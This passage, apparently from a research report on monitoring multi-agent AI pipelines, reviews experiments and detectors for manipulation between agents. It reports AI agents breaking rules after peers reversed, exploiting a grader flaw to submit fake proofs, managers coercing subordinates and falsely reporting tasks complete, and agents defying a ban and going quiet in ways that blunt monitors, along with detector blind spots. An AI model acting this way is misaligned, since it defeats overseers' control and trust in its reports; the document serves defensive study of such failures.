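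Helm and colleagues note a related weakness in their own method. A live version needs a reference period to set its coordinates, and an agent that misbehaves during that period influences the scale the monitor later uses to measure it.

Şenol's experiments show that a bad baseline can make a chart unusable. When the models worked from the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60 per cent in the first five turns to about 10 per cent after turn 20. It fell even in the conversations where the questions never became harder, which were supposed to show normal behaviour, so most versions of the accuracy monitor had no threshold that kept false alarms below 5 per cent. Comparing the models' accuracy with and without the full history at the same stage of the conversation made the failure obvious. In the easy conversations, they answered 82 to 86 per cent of the later questions correctly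 when given a correct summary of the current state, against 10 to 14 per cent with the full history.

The operator could also compare the quote worker with something other than its own past, such as a worker from a different model family that receives the same orders. A large difference would deserve investigation, even if neither worker's chart showed a change. Agreement would offer only limited reassurance, because similar training rewards may have given both models the same bad habit.

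Some signals don't need a reference period. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that the centre of a CUSUM can be either a target value or an estimate from early data. The target for the influence of wording is zero, because an irrelevant line about urgency should not change the reviewer's verdict, even if it always has. The target for false claims about tool calls is also zero, but honest errors will keep the rate above it, and people have to examine a sample to find out how much of the excess those errors account for.

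For other signals, the best protection is to audit the reference period before using it. If auditors read 3,000 random runs from those 60 days and find no manipulation, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at about 0.1 per cent, provided they would have recognised it. The baseline could still include 100 manipulative runs a day.

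## Experiments on how agents influence one another

An operator who audits a live pipeline can see what a worker agent did after reading another agent's message, but not what it would have done otherwise. Experimenters can find out by controlling what each agent reads. Four relevant experiments were published between October 2025 and October 2026. Two compared controlled conditions, and the other two put groups of agents into a shared environment and recorded what happened.

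### Persuasion failed where example worked

Check Point, a security software company, tested whether teammates could get an agent to break a rule (Laurmaa, 2026, *Peer pressure works on AI agents*). The company placed one agent in a simulated finance team and asked it for a report. The report needed a file from a folder that the agent's instructions told it not to open, so an obedient agent had to say that it could not proceed and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a message board with updates from ten teammates. Check Point scripted all the updates, which let it repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

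The designers aimed for an agent that would break the rule in about half of runs before anyone tried to influence it. The actual baseline was 33 per cent in some series of runs and 44 per cent in another:

| Teammates' messages | Baseline | Share of runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| They insist that the restriction no longer applies and that several of them have read the file | 33 per cent | 11 per cent |
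| They argue that three blocked tickets cost more than a brief look | 33 per cent | 9 per cent |
| One asks the agent to return an earlier favour | 33 per cent | 17 per cent |
| One reverses its position and opens the file | 33 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Four reverse | 44 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Eight reverse | 44 per cent | 98 per cent |

All three kinds of persuasion backfired. When a teammate told the agent that it was choosing the worse option, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical". The teammates who reversed had first agreed to obey the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. Violations went up even though these teammates gave no reasons and asked for nothing.

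News that others had broken the rule can't be the whole explanation, since the insistent teammates also claimed to have read the file. Laurmaa suggests that teammates who first agree to the rule and then change their minds seem to be responding to new information, whereas those who argue for a violation from the start are easier to recognise as applying pressure. That seems plausible, but these conditions don't isolate this effect. A cleaner test would need teammates who report opening the folder without having promised not to and without arguing for it.

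The size of the effect also depends on how often the agent already breaks the rule, because an agent that does so about half the time is easy to influence in either direction. Eight reversals multiplied the odds of a violation by about 62, and a single reversal by about 1.9. If the same factors applied to a worker that breaks a rule in one run in 10,000, eight reversals would raise its rate to about 62 in 10,000, but a single reversal would raise it only to about 2 in 10,000. Check Point's results don't show whether the factors would be the same for such a worker.

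In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or contractors. Each shopping agent had to find the cheapest business that offered everything its customer wanted. To test persuasion, they put manipulative text into a business's description: fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, or a prompt injection. The control used an honest description.

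Shopping agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded little, although the stronger of two prompt injections swayed Gemini in the restaurant market. Fake awards and invented reviews brought in extra payments from two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Prompt injection often captured every payment from those two models and GPT-4o.

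Timing had a much larger effect than persuasion. The shopping agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely took the third. The bias was weakest in the contractor market with GPT-4.1, which accepted the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every persuasive tactic, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A quote worker could exploit the same bias in an orchestrator, without using any persuasive language, by reporting Northfield's price before Calder's site has had time to answer.

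These models are at least a year old, so the individual rates may no longer hold. Check Point's agent, which ran on what Laurmaa calls a leading frontier model, also resisted persuasion, suggesting that this part of the result still holds. An operator can test whether its orchestrator favours early reports by replaying stored decisions with the same reports in a different order.

Better reasoning may not protect a model from following its peers. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, most models became less inclined to follow the majority as groups grew, but those with the strongest reasoning could still reach agreement in groups of over a thousand. Rank also mattered in a study covered by Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, where agents in junior roles were easier to persuade and more likely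 to follow unsafe requests from those above them. If that holds in pipelines, an orchestrator will be able to mislead its workers more easily than they can mislead it.

### How a shortcut spread through 100 agents

Google DeepMind let agents write to one another freely, whereas Check Point chose every message its agent read. The DeepMind study was meant to show how a large group collaborates. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes its 100 agents, which all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating. The first agent to get a proof accepted locked that problem for the others.

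About an hour into the run, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader that let worthless proofs pass. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the group had honestly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. The grader accepted proofs for the other 34 in the next 28 minutes. The worthless proofs went into the library like any others, so agents looking for good techniques found them, worked out the method and saved it in their own notes. Agents also spread it through private messages.

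Of the 100 agents, 62 never noticed the exploit. Of the 38 that did, nine dismissed the rules outright and 29 at first refused to use it. Five of those 29 (17 per cent) later began to cheat, while the other 24 objected in some way. There was no comparison run in which agents knew of the exploit but saw nobody use it, so this percentage doesn't measure the influence of peers. The agents were also competing for a shrinking pool of problems, and could see that cheating went unpunished.

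An operator could have detected the fake proofs from the records in several ways. The group's pace nearly doubled, from 0.65 to 1.2 problems a minute, even though the remaining problems were presumably harder. An independent audit of accepted proofs would have exposed the fakes. The 24 objectors also left a kind of evidence that none of the signals described earlier uses. One audited the library and warned three peers. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to exploit it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report, but nobody read the feedback channel until after the run.

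Reading such complaints would take an operator little effort, and in this case more agents objected than cheated. But when manipulation is rare, unfounded complaints could outnumber justified ones. If agents in the purchasing assistant complained without cause in one run in 1,000, the operator would receive about 100 unfounded complaints a day. We can't tell from the DeepMind run how often agents complain when nothing is wrong.

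It's also debatable how much of this was manipulation between models. The cheating agents misled the grader, an ordinary program, but didn't disguise what the method did when they passed it on to one another. By the working rule, only the submissions count as manipulation, and the method spread among the agents through imitation and instruction. A language model reviewer might have noticed the trick, or it might have accepted a false explanation that a program would ignore.

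*Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives more direct evidence of models pressuring other agents without being told to. It tested six models as managers of AI subordinates that would not comply. Grok and Gemini both escalated their pressure and then falsely reported that the task was complete. Comparing reports with tool records could reveal the false reports, but not the coercion that came before them.

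Some of these models may have been responding to the test itself. DeepSeek, the only one whose reasoning was fully visible, showed signs of recognising the test in 10 of 30 conversations. The same post notes that it tended to escalate further in those conversations, so awareness of being tested could have encouraged the coercion. When the experimenters presented the manager as a coordinator of equals, those signs appeared in only 4 of 30 conversations while escalation stayed near its maximum, which is some evidence against that explanation. At least one of DeepMind's agents also guessed that somebody had planted the problems to test it.

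### A stored link that resurfaced after 46 hours

The DeepMind run lasted less than an hour and a half. Emergence, a startup that builds agent systems for businesses, ran simulated towns for more than two weeks to see what happens when agents carry influence forward in their memories. It released the results of the experiment, Emergence World 2, in September 2026, as Barkley reported in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026).

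The business magazine Inc. Russia describes eight towns of ten agents each. In each of seven towns, all the agents ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth town mixed several models. The agents earned a digital currency, voted on laws, built tools and remembered past events. The town that ran on Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy. Most of the others lasted 16 days.

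Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers sent three waves of malicious messages. The first contained a link from an unknown sender, the second appeared to come from a fellow resident, and the third contained its instructions in the message itself. Agents in all seven remaining towns recognised the threat and warned the others, but some of them went on using the malicious content, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. As Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* points out, someone checking immediately after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

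This was one delayed action by one agent, so it shows that memory can revive an influence, but not how often it does. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes the platform the company built for its first study, suggests how this could happen. Each agent had an automatic record of events and conversations, a diary of its own summaries, and a set of labels for its relations with others, such as how far it trusted them. The record preserves the original message, but a diary entry may keep only the agent's conclusion, and a trust label can remain after the agent has lost all memory of why it applied it.

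Suppose the purchasing assistant's workers shared a file of notes about suppliers. After one timeout on Monday, the quote worker writes, "Calder never answers, so don't waste time on it." On Wednesday, 46 hours later, another run reads the note and skips Calder. That run's trace contains the note but not the timeout that prompted it, and at 100,000 runs a day, about 190,000 other runs have happened in between. The operator can trace the decision back to the timeout only if each note includes the identifier of the run that wrote it.

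Copying the agents would help measure such an influence. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated societies of 50 agents, with frozen copies made regularly of each agent, including its memory. The copies were questioned outside the running world so that the questions could not affect what happened in it. An operator could make two copies of a worker, delete the note about Calder from one, and give both the same orders.

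False information also kept circulating after a correction. On the tenth day, the Emergence researchers showed all the agents a forged memo about a planned law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including the towns. According to Inc. Russia, no town checked the claim before acting on it. The Gemini town passed a law to preserve its heritage within 78 minutes. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version continued to spread. The Claude town took two days to correct it. A correction in the log is therefore poor evidence that a false claim no longer influences agents.

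The most persistent influence in the experiment came from the agents themselves. Agents in the Claude town decided that they needed to contact people outside the simulation, divided up the work and eventually received replies from four real people. The shared goal survived four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the agents' instructions. When the researchers closed off access, the agents agreed on a "vow of silence", and their messages to one another fell by about 81 per cent. Such a silence would make a monitor that adds up small shifts across messages less sensitive. With 19 per cent of the messages, the accumulated shift over a given period, measured in its own standard deviations, would be √0.19, or 44 per cent, of its previous size.

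Emergence's results call for caution, partly because each model ran alone in only one town. A second Claude town might have ignored the outside world, and the difference between the Gemini and DeepSeek towns could be due to chance. The summary that none of the eight towns resisted all the attacks also includes the Grok town, which had collapsed before the forged memo appeared.

The same problem affects a result from the company's first study in May. Agents running on Claude broke no rules in a town of their own but committed theft and intimidation in a town shared with agents running on other models, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. If this happens regularly, testing each worker separately will miss some of what a pipeline of mixed models does. But the result comes from one mixed town, and the company that ran it sells this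 kind of agent and argues for an additional safety layer around them.

### When agents leave their peers out of the explanation

Check Point's agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had reversed its position, and it never cited a teammate as a reason. In about 90 per cent of these cases it gave no reason at all. In the rest, it cited an unverified message saying the restriction no longer applied. Yet the agent was able to cite its teammates, since in one run, before they reversed their position, it justified obeying the rule by saying that "all agents confirm restriction is explicit".

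The count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about 40 of the 400 violations came with an explanation. By the rule of three, an agent that mentioned peers in up to 7.5 per cent of its explanations could still produce none in 40. Some of the omissions may also have been accurate. With eight reversals, the agent opened the folder in 98 of every 100 runs, and it would have done so in 42 to 44 of those runs without them. The reversals therefore made the difference in 55 to 57 per cent of the violations, and in the rest there may have been no peer influence to report. But if even a third of the 40 explanations should have mentioned a teammate, it is very unlikely that none would do so by chance.

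DeepMind's agents were more forthcoming about their peers. After watching peers cheat without consequences, one of them reasoned that the threat of rejection in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, an agent also mentioned that its peers were breaking the rules. The difference could come from the model or from what the agents had to explain. An agent can cite unpunished peers as evidence about enforcement, but Check Point's reversing teammates gave no argument to repeat. A few quoted messages also don't establish how often the five converts mentioned their peers.

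Operators can judge peer influence better by replaying an agent's decision with and without a peer's message than by relying on the agent's stated reasons. By the same standard as before, detecting the effect of one reversal, a rise from 33 to 48 per cent, takes about 165 replays with the message and 165 without. For eight reversals, roughly ten of each would be enough. Both tests require a record of every message the agent had read, in order.

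### Why persuasive wording can point the wrong way

A monitor that counted persuasive phrases would have done badly in Check Point's experiment. All three kinds of persuasion would look suspicious, including the request to return a favour, a textbook case of reciprocity, but they made violations less common. Messages like "I've reconsidered and opened the file", which contains no urgency, flattery or claim to authority, led to nearly universal rule-breaking.

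In the Microsoft market, the persuasive text was blatant, with capital letters and invented awards, but it mainly worked on weaker models. Counting such phrases is therefore more useful in pipelines where small, cheap models make decisions. With stronger models, the count mostly records failed attempts. An operator might still want to know about those, since a worker that keeps trying could eventually find something that works.

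Word lists can also go out of date as agents develop their own ways of writing. *Нова притеснителна симулация*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that the language of every town had changed by the end of Emergence World 2. Agents on GPT-5.5 dropped grammar and abbreviated their messages, while those on Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and full of jargon. Satya Nitta, Emergence's chief executive, sees clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. But shorter messages also save effort, so abbreviation alone doesn't show that the agents intended to hide anything.

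Laurmaa recommends monitoring behaviour by reviewing any case in which several agents abandon the same restriction within a short time. This would have caught Check Point's reversals whatever their wording. It would also raise a false alarm whenever the operator had actually lifted a restriction, so the monitor needs a log of rule changes.

Comparing the teammates' claims with tool records would have exposed the scripted reversals, because none of those teammates had opened anything. The comparison doesn't help when the reports are true. In a follow-up, Check Point used messages from agents that had actually broken the rule, and these messages were as influential as the scripted ones. Such truthful reports aren't manipulation under the working rule, although they can do as much harm.

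### What the experimenters supplied

The four experiments differ in how much of the influence the researchers planted:

| Experiment | Supplied by the researchers | Uninstructed | Evidence in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | All the teammates' messages in the main tests | The agent's decision to break the rule | The order of messages; seldom an explanation |
| DeepMind | The grader, the competition and the shared library | Finding, using, spreading and reporting the flaw | Accepted fakes, private notes, messages, bug reports |
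| Emergence | Malicious messages and a forged memo | Storing and repeating them; contacting outsiders | Memory entries and later actions |
| Microsoft | False claims and injections in business descriptions | The preference for the first offer | Descriptions, order of offers, payments |

None of these experiments shows an agent learning to write false or pressuring messages because another model kept accepting them, which is the central case for the purchasing assistant. DeepMind's cheating agents came closest, as they adopted a method because the grader rewarded it. An experiment to test the central case would train or repeatedly select a quote worker based on its orchestrator's approval, then compare its messages with those of an otherwise identical worker trained or selected based on approval from an audit.

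Influence also depends on which channels connect the agents. Check Point's agent read the posts of ten colleagues before every step, and DeepMind's agents could all search one library. In the purchasing assistant, the quote worker receives little beyond its own assignment, so eight workers that changed their positions couldn't influence it unless the orchestrator passed on their messages or they shared a memory with it. Coding tools that run many workers in parallel on the same files are much closer to these experiments.

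## Tests of automatic detectors on agent logs

Operators seldom know in advance which messages to inspect, so several research groups have built programs that read whole traces and flag the unusual ones. Wang and colleagues reviewed nine studies of such detectors and divided the detectors into two families. One family reduces a run to explicit signals, such as timings or repeated calls, and ignores most of the wording. The other keeps the text and has a model judge it against the task, the expected behaviour or a set of safety rules. Most of the tests below involve attacks by outsiders, so their scores do not apply directly to a worker agent that has developed bad behaviour on its own.

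### Rebuilding a run from a compressed copy

LumiMAS, the system that learns to reproduce normal logs, contains three neural networks and two language model agents. It works like this:

1. It records when each agent starts and finishes, and every model call and tool use in between.
2. One network receives a list of numbers for each agent's turn, such as its duration and token count. A second receives the text of every model output, which an embedding model has converted into numbers.
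3. Each network compresses its sequence and then tries to rebuild the original. A third network does the same with the two compressed versions joined together.
4. If the rebuilt version differs from the original by more than a threshold, LumiMAS flags the run.
5. One language model agent names the type of fault, or calls the run benign after all. Another looks for the agent that introduced the fault.

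Solomon and colleagues simulated over 2,000 normal runs for each application and tested the detector on 200 others, half of them faulty. They provoked hallucinations (invented facts) and bias with sets of questions likely to trigger them. The other faults came from planted attacks, including false information in a user's request, a web page that sent the agent round in circles, and poisoned entries in a database. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to judge the same runs. The agents in these results ran on GPT-4o mini, and the LumiMAS figures are for the third network, before the language model agents step in:

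| Fault | Caught by LumiMAS | Innocent runs it flagged | Caught by GPT-4o | Innocent runs it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Injection in the user's request (average of three attacks) | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Injection through a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| Poisoned database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

Bias was the second-hardest fault for LumiMAS to detect. Solomon and colleagues think this may be because bias comes from the model's training data, so biased and unbiased logs look alike. This is plausible, since a stereotyped answer takes about as long to write as a fair one and uses much the same vocabulary, leaving few differences for the networks to detect. GPT-4o, which could assess what the answers meant, caught nearly all the biased ones.

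LumiMAS did worst on the poisoned database, where it flagged normal runs slightly more often than faulty ones. Poisoning changes what an agent reads but may not change how long it works. The network that used only timings and counts flagged 75 per cent of normal runs, while the one that used only text flagged 28 per cent. Combining the two gave worse results than using text alone.

LumiMAS takes little computing time. It trains in about five minutes on a graphics processor and checks a run in 0.057 seconds on average, against 8.4 seconds for GPT-4o. Checking the purchasing assistant's 100,000 daily runs would take LumiMAS about an hour and a half, while the GPT-4o judge would need ten copies running all day. The judge used 2,200 to 6,600 tokens per run in these tests, so it would also use 220 to 660 million tokens a day.

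### Learning which tool calls belong together

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that ignores the agents' messages and uses only the order, inputs and outputs of their tool calls. An operator can collect these at the gateway between the agents and their tools, without access to prompts or reasoning.

TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels by how early they appear in normal runs. Tools that appear in either order share a level. In one example, a clinic assistant sends patients to the right department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the assistant may look up either one first. TraceAegis therefore splits the run into two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry. A language model then writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges similar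 rules. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis checks whether every unit in it has occurred before. If so, a language model checks whether the conditions in the rules hold.

The test used the clinic assistant and a purchasing assistant for a car manufacturer. For each, Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal traces and produced 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained sequences that never occur in normal work, caused by improper requests or malicious tool responses. The other half followed a familiar sequence but made no sense, for example by sending a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division.

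The paper gives precision, recall (the share of abnormal traces caught) and accuracy, from which the false-positive rate follows. With GPT-OSS-120B as the language model, TraceAegis caught 280 of the 300 abnormal purchasing traces at a precision of 0.940. It must therefore have raised 280 × 0.060 / 0.940, or about 18, false alarms. The reported accuracy fits a test with 300 normal traces, so the false-positive rate was about 6 per cent. The same calculation for all five models gives:

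| Language model | Clinic: caught | Clinic: false positives | Purchasing: caught | Purchasing: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97% | 9% | 93% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |

In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 misdirected requests, depending on the model. When runs were not split into units, accuracy on the clinic assistant with GPT-OSS-120B fell from 95 to 42 per cent because the rules for different departments were mixed together.

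Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's bug-finding agent, in an exercise where the company's own staff attacked the agent. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the sequence of calls. In one, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running its final check. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this exercise and no running cost for any of the tests.

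TraceAegis would probably miss the quote worker's false report about the three suppliers. The lie is in a message, and TraceAegis doesn't read messages. The missing call to Imber is visible in the tool records, but the remaining calls form units that have all occurred before, and the language model that checks conditions is instructed to tolerate missing items.

### A graph with language models as judges

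SentinelAgent compares the actual contacts between agents in a pipeline with those the design allows, and also checks the content passed along each link. Granite Guardian, a guard model, looks for signs that an agent has received a malicious prompt or invented a tool call, while LlamaFirewall checks the exchanges between agents for injected instructions. SentinelAgent then compares the run's path through the graph of links with a library of known attack paths. If the path matches one but the checks flagged nothing on it, SentinelAgent repeats them with a stricter setting, and passes the case to a person if they still find nothing.

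A language model drafts the library before the system goes live, and security experts correct it. He et al. considered treating every unexpected path as an attack, but rejected this because it would cause too many false alarms.

SentinelAgent's evaluation is little more than a demonstration. In the email assistant, the researchers built two attacks, one that sends a fake reply in the user's name and one that extracts private calendar details. In Magentic-One, they hid malicious code in a request for a summary. SentinelAgent detected all three. The email attacks are a reasonable challenge because they follow the same route as legitimate replies and differ only in content. But the same researchers designed the attacks and the library of attack paths, and they don't say how many normal runs the monitor wrongly flagged. Even if the three attacks had been a random sample, detecting all of them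 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent, since a monitor with that rate would catch all three about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The case studies also give no cost figures, though cost must grow with the number of messages because the guard models have to read each one.

### Monitors that read only part of a run

Some newer designs act before a run ends. ToolSafe, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues describe, checks each proposed tool call against the user's request and the history so far. MAStitch assesses each agent separately, then combines those assessments with the context of the whole run. Of the nine detectors, the survey classifies only MAStitch and LumiMAS as having been shown to work on multi-agent systems during a run.

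Other methods are meant for traces too long for a model to judge well in one reading. In one, a model summarises the trace in stages. Another extracts the relevant fragments and passes only those to the judge. Wang and colleagues warn that if the first step drops the decisive fragment, later steps cannot recover it.

In the chair order, a monitor that can read only two of the seven model calls, chosen at random, has a 29 per cent chance of reading the quote worker's, which is the only one that records the timeout and the missing call to Imber. The monitor could do better by choosing calls with a signal that takes little compute, such as whether a worker made fewer tool calls than its assignment required. But a monitor that picks out suspicious-sounding messages will probably skip "I checked all three suppliers", because that message sounds like good work.

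### Loud faults and quiet habits

Planted faults are often much easier to detect than the behaviour they stand in for. The web page in the LumiMAS test sent the agent to one address after another, which made the run longer and repeated the same steps. LogBERT, an older method that uses only the sequence of events in a log, caught 97 per cent of those runs and flagged 5 per cent of fault-free ones. When tested on bias, it flagged 87 per cent of fault-free runs.

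Of the failures in these tests, bias and hallucination are the closest to emergent manipulation, because they come from the model itself. LumiMAS caught about two thirds of each. However, the questions that provoked them were unlike ordinary work. A worker that learned to overstate its checks would do so on ordinary orders, including those in the training logs.

The combined network in LumiMAS could in principle detect a mismatch between a worker's words and actions, which Solomon and colleagues give as one reason for combining the two. When a worker claims three checks but makes only one, the text looks normal but the number of tool calls is low. However, none of their planted faults was a false report of this kind, and they say LumiMAS isn't primarily designed to detect incomplete or incorrect verification, which would include the quote worker's failure.

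LumiMAS may misidentify the fault even when it flags the right run. Its diagnostic agent often mistook deliberate attacks for hallucinations, because an answer that an attacker has distorted can look like an ordinary mistake. An operator who relied on those labels would probably mistake manipulation for error, too.

Planted faults are still useful because they show whether a detector reacts to a particular kind of evidence. A detector that misses a crude fault is unlikely to catch a subtle version of it. But a 94 per cent detection rate for looping agents is no reason to expect a similar rate for false reports.

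### From 100 innocent test runs to 100,000 a day

On average across all the attacks and faults, LumiMAS caught 77 per cent of faulty runs and wrongly flagged 26.7 per cent of normal ones. On 100,000 normal runs a day, that would be about 26,700 false alerts. In the test, three quarters of its alerts were correct because half of the runs were faulty. With ten manipulative runs a day, about one alert in 3,500 would be correct, assuming LumiMAS catches manipulation as often as it caught the planted faults.

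According to Solomon and colleagues, the language model that reviews flagged runs reduces the false-positive rate by about 60 per cent on average, which would leave some 10,700 false alerts a day. TraceAegis would produce between 3,300 and 7,700 a day with its two best models. Its lowest false-positive rate, with Gemini 2.0 Flash in the purchasing test, would mean about 1,000, roughly as many as the invented monitor raised in the earlier example.

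Part of the problem is how researchers set the threshold. Solomon and colleagues chose theirs to give the best F1 score, an average of precision and recall, on a validation set in which half of the runs were faulty. Suppose a loose threshold catches 90 per cent of faulty runs and flags 30 per cent of normal ones, while a strict threshold catches 50 per cent and flags 1 per cent. On a half-faulty set, the loose threshold has an F1 score of 0.82 and the strict one 0.66, so this method would select the loose one. In live traffic with one faulty run in 10,000, the strict threshold's alerts would be about 17 times as likely to be correct. An operator could therefore get better results than the published ones from the same detector by choosing a stricter threshold, although it would miss more faults.

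The tests are also too small to show that any detector is good enough. If a monitor raised no false alarms on 100 innocent runs, the rule of three would put its false-positive rate below 3 per cent, which could still mean up to 3,000 false alerts a day on 100,000 runs. For half of the alerts to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.009 per cent, and showing that would take about 33,000 innocent runs without a false alarm.

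An operator can measure a detector's false-positive rate more easily than a researcher can. If manipulation is rare, almost every alert on live traffic is false, so the share of runs that the detector flags in an ordinary week is a good estimate of that rate and requires no labels. The operator then needs planted faults only to estimate how much the detector catches.

### When the pipeline changes

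These tests give little evidence of whether a detector will keep working after the next update. Wang and colleagues credit seven of the nine approaches, including LumiMAS, with working across different agent systems. However, this means that the method works when researchers apply it afresh to each system, which is a much weaker claim than that a trained detector still works after a system changes. LumiMAS needs a separate detector for each application. Solomon and colleagues report that rewording a task without changing its meaning usually did no harm, but replacing a tool made retraining necessary.

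Retraining is quick, but like choosing a new reference period for a control chart, it can cause bad behaviour that arrived with the update to be treated as normal. TraceAegis has a related weakness because new traces can add permitted tool sequences to its model of normal behaviour but cannot remove any. A sequence added by one bad run would stay permitted until someone rebuilt the model from scratch.

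False-positive rates don't carry over from one task to another. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, TraceAegis had the lowest rate of all in the purchasing test (1 per cent) and one of the highest in the clinic test (16 per cent). Liu and colleagues had built a separate set of rules for each assistant, so the difference didn't come from reusing one assistant's rules for another. An operator who chose a model based on the purchasing result could get far more false alarms than expected in other parts of the company.

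### Blind spots shared with the agents

When the operator uses the same model, or a close relative, for both the quote worker and its monitor, the two have learned from similar data and feedback. If training taught the worker that a confident summary is good work, it may have taught the monitor the same, and the monitor will then approve sentences it should question. A second monitor from the same family would add little, because it would tend to miss the same runs.

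The LumiMAS results are consistent with the worry that a judge overlooks failures by models from its own family, but they don't prove it. GPT-4o detected only 21 per cent of the hallucinations by GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, and only 28 per cent when it could search the web. But hallucinations are hard to spot without a reference answer, and Solomon and colleagues did not test a judge from another family on the same runs. GPT-4o also detected 93 per cent of the biased runs, so it did not overlook every kind of failure by a related model.

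In another comparison, they had the agents repeat each task three more times and flagged answers that disagreed with the majority. This caught 83 per cent of the hallucinations but also flagged 46 per cent of the runs without hallucinations. The method works when a model's errors vary between attempts. A learned habit would appear in most attempts, so the method would not flag it.

A usual remedy is to combine monitors from different model families. How much this helps depends on whether they miss different runs, which can't be determined from detection rates alone. Without TraceAegis's rules, DeepSeek-V3 caught 84 of the 150 misdirected purchases and Qwen3 caught 86. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 28, and the pair would catch about 122. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, the pair would catch 86, the same as Qwen3 alone. Liu and colleagues don't report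 the overlap. DeepSeek-V3 with the rules caught 130, so giving it the rules helped more than adding Qwen3 would have, even if the two models' misses were independent.

The pilot study of reviewers from different model families, described earlier, gives some support for mixing, but that comparison concerned wrongly rejected answers, not missed faults. Some weaknesses are also common to many models. A pressuring message might well get past a mixed panel, since persuasive phrases worked on every grader in *Can You Trick the Grader?*

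Combining monitors that work in different ways is more promising than combining monitors from different companies. The networks in LumiMAS were three times as good as GPT-4o at catching hallucinations, but GPT-4o was much better at catching bias. A program that compares reports with tool records would add a third kind of evidence, and its results would not depend on how confidently a report is worded.

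Human reviewers can catch what the models miss, but these studies barely test that. In SentinelAgent, people correct the list of expected behaviour and decide the doubtful cases, but He and colleagues don't measure how many mistakes this prevents. The experts who rated LumiMAS's explanations for Solomon and colleagues broadly approved of them. But they could see the correct answer for every case, so their ratings don't show whether someone reading the same log without it would notice the monitor's mistakes.

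## What monitoring of live AI services has measured and missed

Planted faults show what a detector can catch, but not how often faults occur in ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some fault rates from real traffic or from samples that resemble it. Each has also described a failure in its own service that its tests did not reveal.

### Deception in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with that model, counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions the model took. The quote worker's claim to have checked three suppliers would qualify. OpenAI ran a monitor on the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8 per cent of responses from o3, an older model, and 2.1 per cent from a near-final version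 of gpt-5-thinking.

On an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, the monitor had a precision of 81 per cent and caught 84 per cent of the deceptive ones. Precision measured on a test set may not hold for live traffic. If it did hold for o3, about 0.9 of the 4.8 percentage points would be false alarms. If the monitor raised false alarms just as often on gpt-5-thinking, only 1.2 of that model's 2.1 points would be real, and the monitor's precision on it would be 57 per cent. Deception would then have fallen by 69 per cent between the two models, whereas flags fell by 56 per cent. The card gives no false-positive rate for ordinary traffic, so an outsider can't properly correct the rates for classifier error.

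The rates also mix trivial cases with serious ones. In the one category where gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3, it left out citations that its instructions required, often because it had nothing relevant to cite.

Tests designed to provoke deception gave much higher figures. When OpenAI disabled the models' browsing tools, o3 was deceptive in 61 per cent of responses and gpt-5-thinking in 11 per cent. When it removed the images from questions about images, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. These rates don't represent ordinary use, but a supplier's site that times out is a lot like a broken tool, so the quote worker could be far less honest in runs where that happens than its overall rate suggests.

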